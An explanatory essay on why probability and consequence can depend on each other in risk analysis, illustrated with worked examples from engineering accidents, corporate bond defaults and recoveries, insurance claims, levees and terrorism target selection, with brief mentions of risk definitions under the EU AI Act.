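# Dependence between probability and consequence in risk analysis, and when one can be held fixed to compare two scenarios

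## What does it mean for probability and consequence to depend on each other?

Risk analysis is the practice of estimating what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how much harm would follow. Nuclear engineers, insurers, banks and security agencies all do it, and most of them at some point multiply a probability by a consequence, meaning the size of the harm in a unit such as deaths or dollars. For a reactor accident that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, the product is $100,000 a year.

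Probability and consequence often depend on each other, even though multiplying them makes them look like separate facts that an analyst can find independently and then combine. For example, an earthquake strong enough to break a dam may also have blocked the roads out of the valley below it, so the conditions that make the flood likely also make it deadlier. Depending on exactly what the analyst multiplied, the product may be correct however closely the two terms are linked, or it may be wrong by a large factor.

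### Risk as a set of scenarios

Much quantitative work starts from a definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, where Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. A scenario here is a specified course of events, with a cause or an actor, a target and an outcome. The risk is the whole set of triplets. Adding up the probabilities from the most damaging scenario down gives a risk curve, which shows the probability of at least a given amount of damage.

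Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence rather than probability *times* consequence. For a single scenario, multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For many scenarios, it gives the mean of the risk curve, which is the expected loss, or the average consequence weighted by probability, per year or per attempt. In their view, a single number was "not a big enough concept" to convey a risk. They accepted that reducing the curve to one number lets people rank risks but loses a great deal of information.

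Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes, but notes that the word can also mean only the probability that a system fails in a given period. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, say the most straightforward reading of "combination" is expected loss, but object that using it can mean classifying an extreme harm as minimal risk if its probability is low enough.

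### Variability and uncertainty

The word "probability" has two meanings, which Kaplan and Garrick separated. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, which is a fact about the world even if the trials are only imagined, and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which depends on what the analyst knows.

The US National Academies illustrated the difference with the Space Shuttle. If many thousands of missions were flown, some fraction of them would lose the vehicle. That fraction is a single number, but nobody knew it, so an analyst could only express uncertainty about this parameter by drawing a curve over its possible values, higher over those the evidence better supported.

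Variability is real difference among the members of a population. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the turbine trip, an unplanned shutdown of the turbine in a power plant. Some plants have more trips per year than others, and would even if every rate were known exactly. An engineer estimating the rate at one plant also faces uncertainty, which shrinks as that plant's record grows. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) therefore treats variation across a population as a matter of frequency and distinguishes it from confidence.

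### Why the product needs no independence

Let A be an event and L the loss, and suppose that L is zero whenever A does not happen. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

E[L] = P(A) × E[L | A] + P(not A) × 0 = P(A) × E[L | A].

Here E[L | A] is the conditional consequence, the average consequence given that the event has occurred. The equation is an identity that follows from the definition of an average. It does not assume that probability and consequence are independent, and the loss does depend on whether the event happens.

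A hazardous event can lead to a range of consequences, each with its own probability. In their lecture slides *The Words of Risk Analysis*, which share Kaplan's title, Haugen and Rausand trace one accident that begins with gas leaking from a flange. The alarm sounds, the shutdown system fails to stop the flow, the gas ignites, and the firefighting system puts the fire out within about an hour. If the firefighting system had also failed, the same leak would have had much worse consequences.

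In an invented example, leaks happen with probability 0.02 a year, and one in ten ignites. Nine in ten fires stay small and cost $1 million each, the tenth costs $50 million, and a leak that never ignites costs nothing. If the event is "a leak", the conditional consequence is $590,000, and the expected loss is 0.02 × $590,000 = $11,800 a year. If the event is "a fire", the probability falls tenfold to 0.002, the conditional consequence rises tenfold to $5.9 million, and the expected loss is still $11,800 a year. The analyst therefore has to specify the event before either the probability or the consequence has a definite meaning.

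The identity therefore holds even when probability and consequence depend on each other. Dependence causes errors when an analyst replaces the conditional consequence with another number, such as an average over the wrong group, a best guess made separately from the probability, or a figure from a different scenario. These substitutions correspond to three senses in which probability and consequence can depend on each other.

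### Dependence across pooled events

Suppose two groups attempt the same kind of attack over a year.

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Group B | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Both | 101 | | | 10.5 | 510 |

The true expected loss is 510. An analyst who has only pooled figures might multiply the 10.5 expected successes by the average harm an attempt would do if it succeeded. Over the 101 attempts, that average is (100 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) / 101, or about 10.9, so the estimated loss is about 114, less than a quarter of the true value.

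The average harm per *success* is 510 / 10.5, or about 48.6, and 10.5 × 48.6 gives 510 again. The two averages differ because Group B accounts for 1 in 101 attempts but 1 in 21 expected successes. Successes over-represent the group that is more likely to succeed, which in this case is also the group that does the most harm.

The shortcut can also overestimate the loss. If Group B were ambitious but inept, with a 0.01 chance of success, the true expected loss would be 20, but the shortcut would give about 109. The gap is always a covariance, and a later section gives the formula. There is no dependence within each group, because every success by the same group does the same harm. The dependence appears only when the analyst pools the groups, and it disappears if the analyst models them separately and adds the results.

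### Dependence between uncertain parameters

Probability and consequence can also depend on each other without pooling, as with a single dam whose foundation nobody has inspected. If the foundation is sound, the chance of a breach is 0.01 and a breach would do $10 million of damage. If it is weak, the chance is 0.1 and the damage would be $100 million, because the wall would give way all at once. An engineer thinks the two cases are equally likely.

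The engineer's best estimates are 0.055 for the probability and $55 million for the damage. Their product is about $3 million, but the expected loss is $5.05 million, the average of $0.1 million in the sound case and $10 million in the weak one. The difference arises from state-of-knowledge dependence, in which two uncertain parameters are correlated because the same ignorance affects both.

The identity still holds if the damage figure is the expected damage given a breach. Kaplan and Garrick noted that the probability of heads on the next toss of a coin is the mean of one's curve over the possible frequencies of heads, so 0.055 is the right probability for the breach. The $55 million is the wrong damage figure because it assumes a one-half chance that the foundation is weak. A breach would be evidence about the foundation and would raise that chance to ten elevenths. The expected damage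 given a breach is therefore about $92 million, and multiplying it by 0.055 gives the $5.05 million. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for such cases by giving each scenario a joint distribution over its frequency and damage instead of two separate curves.

An inspection of the foundation would remove this dependence. No amount of inspection would make Groups A and B alike.

### Dependence under a change

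The remaining sense concerns comparisons. An analyst sets a baseline scenario beside a modified scenario, which is the same scenario with one change, such as a new safeguard or a new tool in the attacker's hands. The risk ratio is the expected loss in the modified scenario divided by that in the baseline scenario. By the identity, it equals

(P₁ / P₀) × (C₁ / C₀),

where P is the probability of the event, C is the conditional consequence, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the baseline and the modified scenario. If the change leaves the conditional consequence alone, the second factor is 1 and only the probabilities matter. That simplification is the fixed-consequence assumption.

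Kaplan and Garrick illustrated how safeguards reduce risk with an ocean crossing, where the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*. Suppose the liner is 10,000 times less likely to sink but carries 2,000 people instead of two, and that everyone aboard drowns in a sinking. The ratio of probabilities is 0.0001, but the ratio of expected deaths per crossing is 0.1, because switching to the liner also makes a sinking 1,000 times deadlier. For a single passenger, the consequence is one death in either vessel, so the risk ratio is 0.0001. Haugen and Rausand call the passenger's quantity individual risk, and use societal risk for events that kill many people at once. In this example, the consequence can be held fixed when comparing individual risk, but doing so for societal risk would understate the ratio by a factor of 1,000.

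The assumption that harm per success stays fixed between scenarios can hold even when probability and harm are related within each one. In the two-group example they are strongly related, but if both groups doubled their attempts, the expected loss would double to 1,020 and the harm per success would stay at 48.6. That figure would change if one group gained more than the other, as might happen with AI assistance (discussed in a later section).

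### Pairing the wrong probability with the wrong severity

In many safety assessments, the assessor picks a severity class and a probability class for each hazard and reads the risk off a grid, without using averages. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance notes that it can be hard to choose which likelihood to pair with which consequence, because a fire, for example, can end in anything from no harm to multiple deaths.

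Clemens (2000), in *Many Hazard Analyses Conceal Whole-System Risk*, describes a long-standing convention in which the assessor takes the worst credible outcome as the severity and then judges the likelihood of *that outcome*. Haugen and Rausand define the worst credible scenario as the most harmful one that is still plausible, rather than the worst that is physically possible. Under this convention, severity and likelihood refer to the same outcome, but Clemens warns that it can lead an analyst to declare too low a risk. One way this can happen is that the assessment leaves out milder outcomes. For the gas leak, the convention gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year from the $50 million fire, at 0.0002 a year, and omits the $1,800 a year from small fires. The gap is larger where milder outcomes make up more of the loss.

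A more serious mistake is to keep the worst outcome but pair it with the probability of *any* mishap. A risk form from the US Bureau of Indian Affairs can lead to this mistake because it defines probability as the likelihood that a hazard will result in a mishap or loss, and severity as the worst credible consequence. An assessor who follows both definitions literally would give the leak a probability of 0.02 and a cost of $50 million, which makes $1 million a year, about 85 times the true figure.

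Accident counts show how large the error can be when an average consequence is multiplied by the wrong count. Robert Smith, of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, reported 751 rollovers of the US military's mine-resistant armoured vehicles between November 2007 and September 2012. Of these, 21 were fatal, and they killed 32 people. That is an average of about 1.5 deaths per fatal rollover, or about 0.04 per rollover of any kind. Multiplying each average by its own count gives 32 deaths, but multiplying 1.5 by all 751 rollovers gives more than 1,100.

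Clemens also shows how an analyst can hide a risk by dividing an event into narrow component failures. Losing a front wheel at highway speed can cause a fatal crash, and an analyst who lists that hazard has to consider every way the wheel might come off. If the analyst instead lists the failure of the threads on a wheel stud, the entry looks harmless because the surviving studs are built to take the extra load, and no death appears in the table. Clemens calls this a deceit that often passes for superior thoroughness.

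### Per what?

A probability also needs a unit, such as per attempt, per interaction or per year. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain. It may mean that some rain fell on 40 percent of similar days in the past, or that the forecaster expects rain during 40 percent of the day, in which case some rain by evening is close to certain. They apply the same point to AI systems, where the chance that a given interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one does so during the year is much higher because it accumulates over users and time. They worry that providers who assess their own systems will choose whichever interpretation suits them, a practice they call "risk hacking".

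The conditional consequence has to change when the unit the probability refers to changes, for example from one interaction to one year. If each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of doing one unit of harm, independently of the others, and there are ten million interactions a year, the expected loss is 10 units a year. The probability of at least one harmful interaction in the year is above 99.99 percent, but multiplying it by the harm from one interaction gives only about 1. It should be multiplied by the average total harm in years with any harm, which is about 10. The distinction hardly matters for rare events. According to Haugen and Rausand, frequency and probability are nearly equal when the frequency is below roughly 0.01 a year.

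A year is also not always the natural unit for a probability. *Risk assessment frames of reference*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, gives the example of a player whose chances stay the same however often she plays, as long as she keeps her handicap. The number of such events she sees in a year depends on how much she plays, so BCS advises finding out what an event's incidence depends on and stating the probability in those terms. When comparing two scenarios, though, the more natural unit can conceal the change under study. If a tool doubles the number of attempts without changing each attempt's chance of success or harm, the expected loss per year doubles while the expected loss per attempt stays the same.

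## Why do probability and consequence move together in accidents, natural hazards and finance?

Probability and consequence can depend on each other even without an attacker choosing a target, a case the next section covers. The dependence can come from how the analyst defines an event, a cause that affects both terms, differences among the people in a pool, or how people respond to protection. Some of these make likelier events worse, and others make them milder.

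### Where the severity cut-off sits

Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, which shows the probability of at least a given amount of damage, is usually called an exceedance curve. In a hypothetical riverside town with at most one flood a year, the annual probability is 0.08 for a small flood costing $2 million, 0.015 for a medium one costing $20 million, and 0.005 for a large one costing $200 million.

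| What counts as a flood | Yearly probability | Average damage given a flood | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage | 0.10 | $14.6 million | $1.46 million |
| At least $20 million | 0.02 | $65 million | $1.30 million |
| At least $200 million | 0.005 | $200 million | $1.00 million |

Raising the cut-off for a "flood" makes one 20 times less likely and about 14 times as damaging, although the river has not changed. Two agencies that studied this town with different cut-offs would report very different probabilities and damages, and both could be right. The expected loss also falls, because each stricter definition leaves out the damage from smaller floods. It did not fall in the previous section's gas leak example only because leaks that never ignited caused no loss.

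The same pattern appears in car insurance. Shi and Guszcza (2014), in *Modeling of Auto Insurance Claims*, drew a random sample of 100,000 policyholders from Massachusetts records for 2006. Half of the liability claims exceeded $1,464 and a quarter exceeded $3,465. Counting only claims above $1,464 therefore halves the frequency and raises the median claim from $1,464 to $3,465.

Losses from natural hazards often have a tail that roughly follows a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a loss x is proportional to x^(−α). If α is greater than 1, the average loss among events above a cut-off u is

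u × α / (α − 1).

Doubling the cut-off then doubles the conditional consequence and divides the probability by 2^α. With α = 2, the probability falls to a quarter and the product of the two falls by half. With α close to 1, the product hardly falls, because most of the expected loss comes from the largest events.

Insurance data can already contain a cut-off in the form of a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. Shi and Zhao (2020), in *Regression for Copula-Linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims*, explain that if policyholders report every accident, the deductible changes only the amounts paid. If they do not report losses below the deductible, it also changes the number of claims. Of two drivers with identical accidents, the one with the higher deductible will then appear in the insurer's records to have fewer and larger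 accidents. Pooling such drivers creates a negative relationship between frequency and size that does not come from how they drive. Shi and Zhao avoid this by modelling the underlying accidents and treating the deductible as a filter on them.

### A cause that acts on both

In many accidents, the cause also disables whatever would have limited the harm. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the earthquake cut off grid power and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. The disaster also damaged the roads that crews needed to bring in replacement equipment. An analyst who had used data from ordinary years to estimate the chance of a power failure and the time needed to restore power would have been too optimistic about both.

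Such disasters are too rare to show how strong the relationship is. Lending provides better data because borrowers default every year and creditors keep records of what they get back. The recovery rate is the share of the debt that creditors recover after a default. The rest is the loss given default, which is the consequence conditional on default, measured as a share of the amount owed.

John Frye, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, proposed a model in 2000 in which the state of the economy affects both how likely borrowers are to default and how much lenders lose when they do. In a recession, more borrowers default and the collateral behind their loans is worth less. Frye concluded that a severe downturn might lower bond recoveries by 20 to 25 percentage points from their level in a normal year.

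### Defaults and recoveries on corporate bonds

The best-known measurements come from *The Link Between Default and Recovery Rates*, by Altman, Brady and colleagues (2002; final version 2005). They collected the prices of about 1,300 corporate bonds just after default, mainly in the United States, and treated the price as the recovery. For each year from 1982 to 2001, they compared the average recovery with the default rate on high-yield or "junk" bonds, where nearly all defaults occur.

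Defaults reached 1.11 percent of the market in 1993, and recoveries averaged 56.6 cents on the dollar. In 1990, 10.14 percent defaulted and recoveries averaged 23.4 cents. The default rate was about nine times as high in 1990, but the principal lost per dollar of bonds outstanding was about 16 times as high. An analyst who scaled up the 1993 losses by the default rate alone would have underestimated the 1990 losses by almost half.

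Altman and colleagues then fitted regressions to the 20 yearly observations:

| What the regression uses to explain the yearly recovery rate | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Default rate, linear | 51% |
| Default rate, logarithmic | 63% |
| Default rate, its change since last year and the size of the market, linear | 76% |
| The same three variables, with recovery and default rates in logarithms | 87% |
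| Growth of the economy | 9% |
| Change in the growth of the economy | 23% |

In the linear regression, recovery is about 2.6 cents lower for each extra percentage point in the default rate. The weak results for economic growth surprised the researchers, because a model like Frye's predicts that the economy explains much of the variation in recovery. When they added growth to regressions that already included the default rate, its coefficient was not significant and had the wrong sign. They noted that growth and the default rate are strongly correlated, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

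Their own explanation is supply and demand. Few investors specialise in buying the debt of failed companies, and in both 1990–1991 and 2000–2001 the supply of distressed debt was about ten times the money available to buy it. A wave of defaults therefore pushes down the price of defaulted bonds. If this is right, defaults lower recoveries directly, so the two would be related even if no outside cause affected both. The explanation also implies that part of the measured loss falls on investors who sell straight away. A creditor who holds the bond until the bankruptcy ends may recover a different amount.

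Twenty observations are few for a regression with three explanatory variables, so the checks matter. The results held when Altman and colleagues dropped the two years that fitted worst, and when they dropped the recession years. They had also left out Texaco's 1987 bankruptcy, which they regarded as a strategic filing prompted by a lawsuit. Including it would have raised that year's default rate by more than four percentage points and its recovery rate to 82 percent. They acknowledged that this would make the results less impressive, though still significant. Replacing actual default rates with forecasts from a model by Moody's, the rating agency, lowered the share of variation explained to 39 percent, adjusted for the number of variables. This figure is more relevant to an analyst estimating a loss in advance, who has only forecasts to work with.

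Other estimates of the relationship are weaker. Hu and Perraudin (2002), in *The Dependence of Recovery Rates and Defaults*, found a correlation of −0.22 between quarterly default and recovery rates after 1982, compared with −0.72 in the yearly data of Altman and colleagues. Quarterly figures are noisier because some quarters have only a few defaults. When Altman and colleagues tried quarterly data, the share of variation in recovery rates explained by the default rate alone fell from 51 to 24 percent. Hu and Perraudin also counted defaulting issuers instead of dollars, and they first removed the effect of changes in the mix of borrowers. That adjustment makes their estimate better evidence that recoveries fall for similar borrowers, and not only because different kinds of borrowers default in bad years.

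In a 2001 study of four datasets, Mark Carey and Michael Gordy found a correlation close to zero between default rates and losses given default over the full period. The correlation was strong between 1988 and 1998, mostly because losses given default were high in 1990 and 1991. They were not unusually low in years with few defaults. This suggests that the dependence may appear mainly in bad years, in which case a single correlation for all years would describe it poorly. Altman, Resti and Sironi (2003), in *Default Recovery Rates in Credit Risk Modeling*, reviewed evidence from many countries and found that recoveries tend to fall in downturns, when defaults rise.

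The yearly bond data also show that ignoring the dependence underestimates the average loss. The default rate averaged 3.50 percent over the 20 years, and the loss given default averaged 58.2 percent. Multiplying the two averages gives a yearly loss of 2.04 percent of principal. Calculating the loss for each year and then averaging gives 2.27 percent, about 12 percent higher.

In a simulated portfolio of bank loans, Altman and colleagues found a larger gap of about 30 percent. They let the loss given default range from 10 to 50 percent and tied it perfectly to the state of the economy, so the result shows the effect of the strongest possible link. When the loss given default varied by the same amount but at random, the expected loss hardly changed, so uncertainty about recoveries mattered little unless recoveries also moved with defaults.

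### The Basel rule

Bank regulators have written this dependence into their rules. Basel II, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 2004 agreement, sets international standards for the capital that banks hold against losses. If a bank uses its own estimates of loss given default, they must reflect an economic downturn where necessary and cannot be lower than the long-run average loss per default.

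The Basel capital formula needs a downturn figure for loss given default because it adjusts only the default probability for bad conditions. It converts the bank's estimate of default probability in ordinary conditions into the much higher probability expected in a very bad year, one so bad that a worse year should occur only once in a thousand years. Using an average loss given default would therefore combine the probability from a very bad year with the consequence from an ordinary one.

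The minimum addresses the separate problem of how to take the average. In the bond data, recoveries average 41.8 cents on the dollar if every year counts equally, but 35 cents if each year is weighted by its default rate. A default is more likely to fall in a year with many defaults, so 35 cents is the better estimate of what a creditor recovers after one. Multiplying the corresponding loss of 65 cents by the average default rate also gives the right expected loss.

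Altman and colleagues, writing while the Committee was still drafting the agreement, worried that if banks revised their estimates every year, capital requirements would rise in a recession, banks would lend less, and the recession could deepen. Long-run averages would be steadier but would give banks a less current picture of their risks. A downturn estimate avoids some of this instability by keeping the consequence at a bad-year level throughout the cycle, but it overstates the loss to expect in an ordinary year.

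Comparing borrowers can give the opposite result from comparing years. Esa Jokivuolle and Samu Peura modelled bank loans whose collateral tends to rise and fall in value with the borrower's other assets. A strong company defaults only after a very large fall in the value of its assets, and by then its collateral has probably lost much of its value too. A weak company can default after a small fall that leaves the collateral mostly intact. In their model, the bank therefore recovers the most, relative to the collateral's original value, from the borrowers most likely to default.

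### How often people claim and how much

Insurers usually divide the yearly cost of a policy into the number of claims (frequency) and their average size (severity). In the classical model, the two are independent, so the expected cost is the average frequency multiplied by the average severity. *Generalized linear models for dependent frequency and severity of insurance claims* (Garrido, Genest and Schulz, 2015) gives examples of both positive and negative dependence. Claims for flooding and sewer backup tend to be both large and frequent in the same neighbourhoods. In collision insurance, drivers who claim several times a year mostly have minor accidents.

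Two large sets of car insurance records show this negative relationship. Gschlößl and Czado (2007), in *Spatial modelling of claim frequency and claim size in non-life insurance*, studied about 350,000 German policyholders in 2000. Garrido and colleagues studied about 800,000 yearly policy records from a Canadian insurer for 2003 to 2005.

| Claims in the year | German policyholders | Average claim (marks) | Canadian records | Average claim (Canadian dollars) |
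|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,816 | 5,390 | 18,584 | 4,757 |
| 2 | 243 | 4,404 | 301 | 4,121 |
| 3 | 6 | 3,204 | 10 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1 | 331 | 0 | |

Both teams then predicted the average claim from the number of claims and characteristics such as the age of the car. Gschlößl and Czado found that the average claim was about 25 percent lower for a policyholder with two claims than for a similar one with a single claim, with a 95 percent interval from 18 to 32 percent. Their estimates for three and four claims are much lower again, but are based on seven people. In the Canadian data, each additional claim was associated with an average claim about 13 percent smaller.

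Garrido and colleagues also worked out what this does to the premium. Let ν be the expected number of claims, μ a baseline claim size, and θ the strength of the dependence, which is zero if frequency and severity are independent. If the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the expected yearly cost is

ν × μ × exp[ν(e^θ − 1) + θ].

The exponential term corrects for the dependence. The Canadian estimate of θ was −0.14, and policyholders averaged about 0.024 claims a year, so the correction is about 0.87. This would lower the expected cost by 13 percent if the baseline μ stayed the same. But a policyholder with one claim has an average claim of μ × e^θ, so fitting the model to the same data gives a higher μ, which cancels almost all of the correction. The expected cost rose by 0.1 percent on average, and the changes for individual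 policies ranged from −1.6 to +1.4 percent.

The effect is small because 98 percent of the Canadian policyholders who claimed did so only once. Gschlößl and Czado likewise found that predictions of total cost barely changed. In both datasets the dependence is statistically clear but matters little financially. Garrido and colleagues expect larger effects for types of insurance where the association is stronger.

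An ordinary correlation would have been misleading here. The correlation between the number and average size of claims was 0.68 when Garrido and colleagues recorded the claim size as zero for everyone who made no claim, but −0.02 among people who did claim. The 0.68 arises only because policyholders with no claims were also given a claim size of zero, which would happen however frequency and severity were related.

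Shi, Feng and Ivantsova (2015) later allowed for dependence between the number and size of claims in US car insurance data, in *Dependent frequency–severity modeling of insurance claims*. Their model was better than standard industry models at predicting claims they had held back. Shi and Zhao found a substantial negative relationship between the number and size of claims in property insurance. They linked the two with a copula, a function that a later section explains.

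The relationship can also be positive. In *Modelling dependence between frequency and severity for liability and housing insurance*, Alcoforado, Egídio dos Reis and Pommeret (2026) analysed 15,665 claims from one insurer between 2015 and 2019. For liability insurance they found a strong positive dependence, so policies with more claims also had larger ones. For housing insurance the dependence was negative and slight in most years, but strong in 2016. An estimate of the dependence may therefore have the wrong sign for another type of insurance or the wrong strength for another year.

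Jeong and Valdez point out in *A predictive random effects model of dependent claims* that when the dependence is positive, the expected cost is higher than the product of the two averages, so an insurer that assumes independence charges too little. When the dependence is negative, it charges too much and loses customers to competitors.

### Building behind a levee

People also change their behavior when the probability falls. A levee makes flooding rarer, so the land behind it becomes more attractive to build on, and a flood that does get past the levee does more damage. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White warned that relying on engineering works for protection encouraged people to settle in flood plains. Researchers now call this the levee effect.

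But average damage per flood can rise without any new building. Suppose the town in the first example builds a levee that holds back small and medium floods but not large ones. The yearly probability of a flood falls from 0.10 to 0.005, and the average damage given a flood rises from $14.6 million to $200 million. The average rises only because the smaller floods are removed from it, as happened when the analyst raised the cut-off. But the levee prevents those floods, so the expected loss falls from $1.46 million to $1.00 million a year.

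New building can reverse this gain. If development raises the damage from a large flood by more than 46 percent, the expected loss will be higher than it was before the levee, even though floods are now 20 times rarer. A rise of this size is enough because the floods that the levee stops accounted for less than a third of the original expected loss.

Evidence for the levee effect therefore has to show that people built more than they otherwise would have. Meng Ding and colleagues tested this for the United States in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023) by comparing urban growth in flood plains before and after levee construction. Growth sped up after construction, by roughly twice as much as in the surrounding counties. In Bangladesh, Ferdous and colleagues (2020) compared areas along the Jamuna River with different levels of protection. Where protection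 was stronger, population density had grown more and death rates in the 2017 flood were higher. The higher death rates suggest that protection may also make people less prepared.

Neither comparison proves that levees caused the building. Governments often build levees where a town is already growing or where developers have plans for the land, so faster growth would follow even if the levee had no effect. Comparing a flood plain with its county removes growth shared across the region, but not growth that officials expected in that particular place. The effect also depends on policy. Ding and colleagues found that it had weakened in recent decades, as one would expect if rules on building in flood plains were working.

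Even where the levee effect is real, the expected loss may not increase if the levee is strong enough. Engineers designed the sea defences of the central Netherlands for water levels expected about once in 10,000 years. If the invented town had protection that strong, with a yearly flood probability of 0.0001, damage from a large flood would have to grow 73-fold to return the expected loss to its original level. Homes and businesses behind a levee also have value in years without a flood, so a higher expected loss does not by itself show that building there was a mistake.

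### Which way the dependence runs

The sign of the dependence follows from what differs between the cases under comparison.

| What differs | Where the event is more likely, its consequence is |
|---|---|
| The severity cut-off | Smaller, because the definition takes in milder events |
| The state of the economy | Larger, because recoveries fall as defaults rise |
| The financial strength of borrowers | Smaller in Jokivuolle and Peura's model |
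| The policyholder | Smaller in car collision and property insurance, larger in liability insurance |
| The presence of a levee | Smaller, because milder floods still occur and less stands in the flood plain |

So an analyst cannot take a correlation between probability and consequence from one comparison and use it in another. Suppose a bank expects its default rate to double next year. If the cause is a recession, the bond data suggest that the bank will also lose more on each default. If the rate is doubling because the bank has decided to lend to weaker companies, Jokivuolle and Peura's model implies that it may lose less on each one.

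## How does dependence arise when an attacker chooses the target?

Unlike a flood or a recession, an attacker can compare several targets and pick the one where an attack is most likely to succeed or would do the most damage. The probability of an attack on a given target then depends on how weak the target is and how much harm an attack would do.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts often split the probability of a harmful event into two parts and write

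Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) gives the usual definitions. Threat is the probability of an attack with a particular weapon on a particular target. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs. Consequence is the loss from a successful attack, in deaths, dollars or another unit. If a railway station has a threat of 0.01 a year, a vulnerability of 0.3 and a consequence of 200 deaths, the risk is their product, 0.6 deaths a year.

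*Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, a summary from the US infrastructure security agency CISA, describes a seven-step method for infrastructure owners that uses this formula. A Federation of American Scientists report applies the formula to AI (discussed in a later section).

The formula is the identity from the first section with the probability split into two factors. It therefore holds even for a very calculating attacker, as long as vulnerability and consequence describe the attacks people would actually attempt rather than an attack on a typical day.

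### Choosing the moment

Suppose a stadium holds a match on half of all days. On match days, crowds make security checks harder, so an attack would have a 0.8 chance of success, and a successful one would kill 1,000 people. On other days the chance is 0.2, but the stadium is empty and nobody would die. The average chance of success, or vulnerability, is 0.5 and the average consequence is 500 deaths, so an analyst who multiplies them expects 250 deaths per attack. The analyst therefore ranks the stadium below a depot where an attack always has a 0.6 chance of killing 500 people, which gives 300 expected deaths.

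An attack on the stadium on a random day would kill 400 people on average, because security is weakest on the days with the most people. The stadium should therefore rank above the depot. An attacker who checks the fixture list and attacks on a match day would kill 800 on average.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence” for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008) that methods such as RAMCAP can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk the most. One of his reasons was that the formula leaves out correlations among its terms, and these correlations can reverse its ranking of targets.

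Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that vulnerability also depends on how long an attacker is willing to wait. Suppose an attack's chance of success changes from day to day and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 0.5 will wait two days on average and succeed 75 percent of the time. An attacker who waits for at least 0.9 will wait ten days on average and succeed 95 percent of the time. An inspector who visited on random days would estimate the vulnerability at 50 percent, which is too low for both attackers.

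### Defending one of two targets

The attacker's choice of target matters most when an analyst estimates how much a new defence would help. Suppose an attacker will make one attempt this year, on either a port or a railway station, and wants to maximise expected damage.

| | Chance of success | Damage if the attack succeeds | Expected damage per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 0.5 | $200 million | $100 million |
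| Port with new defences | 0.1 | $200 million | $20 million |
| Station | 0.2 | $400 million | $80 million |

Without the new defences, the attacker chooses the port, so the threat is 1 for the port and 0 for the station. Once the port is defended, the attacker can do more damage at the station and goes there instead. The expected loss falls from $100 million to $80 million, a saving of $20 million. An analyst who kept the original threats fixed would estimate the saving at $80 million.

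This movement of attacks from one target to another is called displacement, and it also changes the conditional consequence. The probability of a successful attack falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the damage from a successful attack doubles because it now happens at the station. The risk ratio is (0.2 / 0.5) × 2 = 0.8. An analyst who predicted the new probability correctly but held the consequence fixed would get 0.4. The consequence rises because the mix of targets hit has changed (a composition change), even though neither target has become more expensive to repair.

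Displacement can also change which defence is best. Suppose the same money could instead reduce the chance of success to 0.3 at the port and 0.15 at the station. An attack on either would then cause $60 million of expected damage, so this shared plan saves $40 million, twice as much as defending the port alone. If the threats are held fixed, the port-only plan appears to save $80 million, twice as much as the shared plan.

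The size of the error depends on how the attacker responds. If the attacker moves to the station with probability d and otherwise still tries the port, the port defences save 80 − 60d million dollars. If the attacker gives up, the defences save the full $100 million, and the fixed-threat calculation understates the benefit. Ezell and colleagues mention an assessment that countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from using such missiles on airliners. The benefit would still depend on whether those terrorists gave up or chose another weapon.

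In the port example, displacement cannot leave the defender worse off, because the attacker had already chosen the most damaging option. But displacement can increase the defender's losses if the two sides value different things. For example, an attacker who first chose a target for its publicity might move to one that is less famous but more crowded.

### What the attacker can find out

The attacker and the defender may also have different information. Brown and Cox gave an example in which an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has 60 percent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. Both sides know these figures. The attacker cares only about success but may be able to do some research before choosing.

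| What the attacker can research | Chance of an attack | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected deaths without defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 1 | 0.6 | 600,000 |
| Plan B only | 1 | 0.72 | 720,000 |
| Both plans | 0.72 | 1 | 720,000 |

Suppose the attacker can find out whether plan B would work, and the chance that it would is 0.6. If it would, the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries plan A, which has a 0.3 chance of working. The chance of success is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. An attacker who can research both plans attacks only if at least one would work, so the chance of an attack is 0.72 and every attack succeeds.

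The threat is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, but the expected loss is not. The threat is 0.72, compared with 1 when the attacker can research neither plan, but the vulnerability is 1 rather than 0.6, so expected deaths are 120,000 higher. Brown and Cox describe this case as the lowest risk to the defender, because it is the only one in which there might be no attack, but that reason applies only to the threat.

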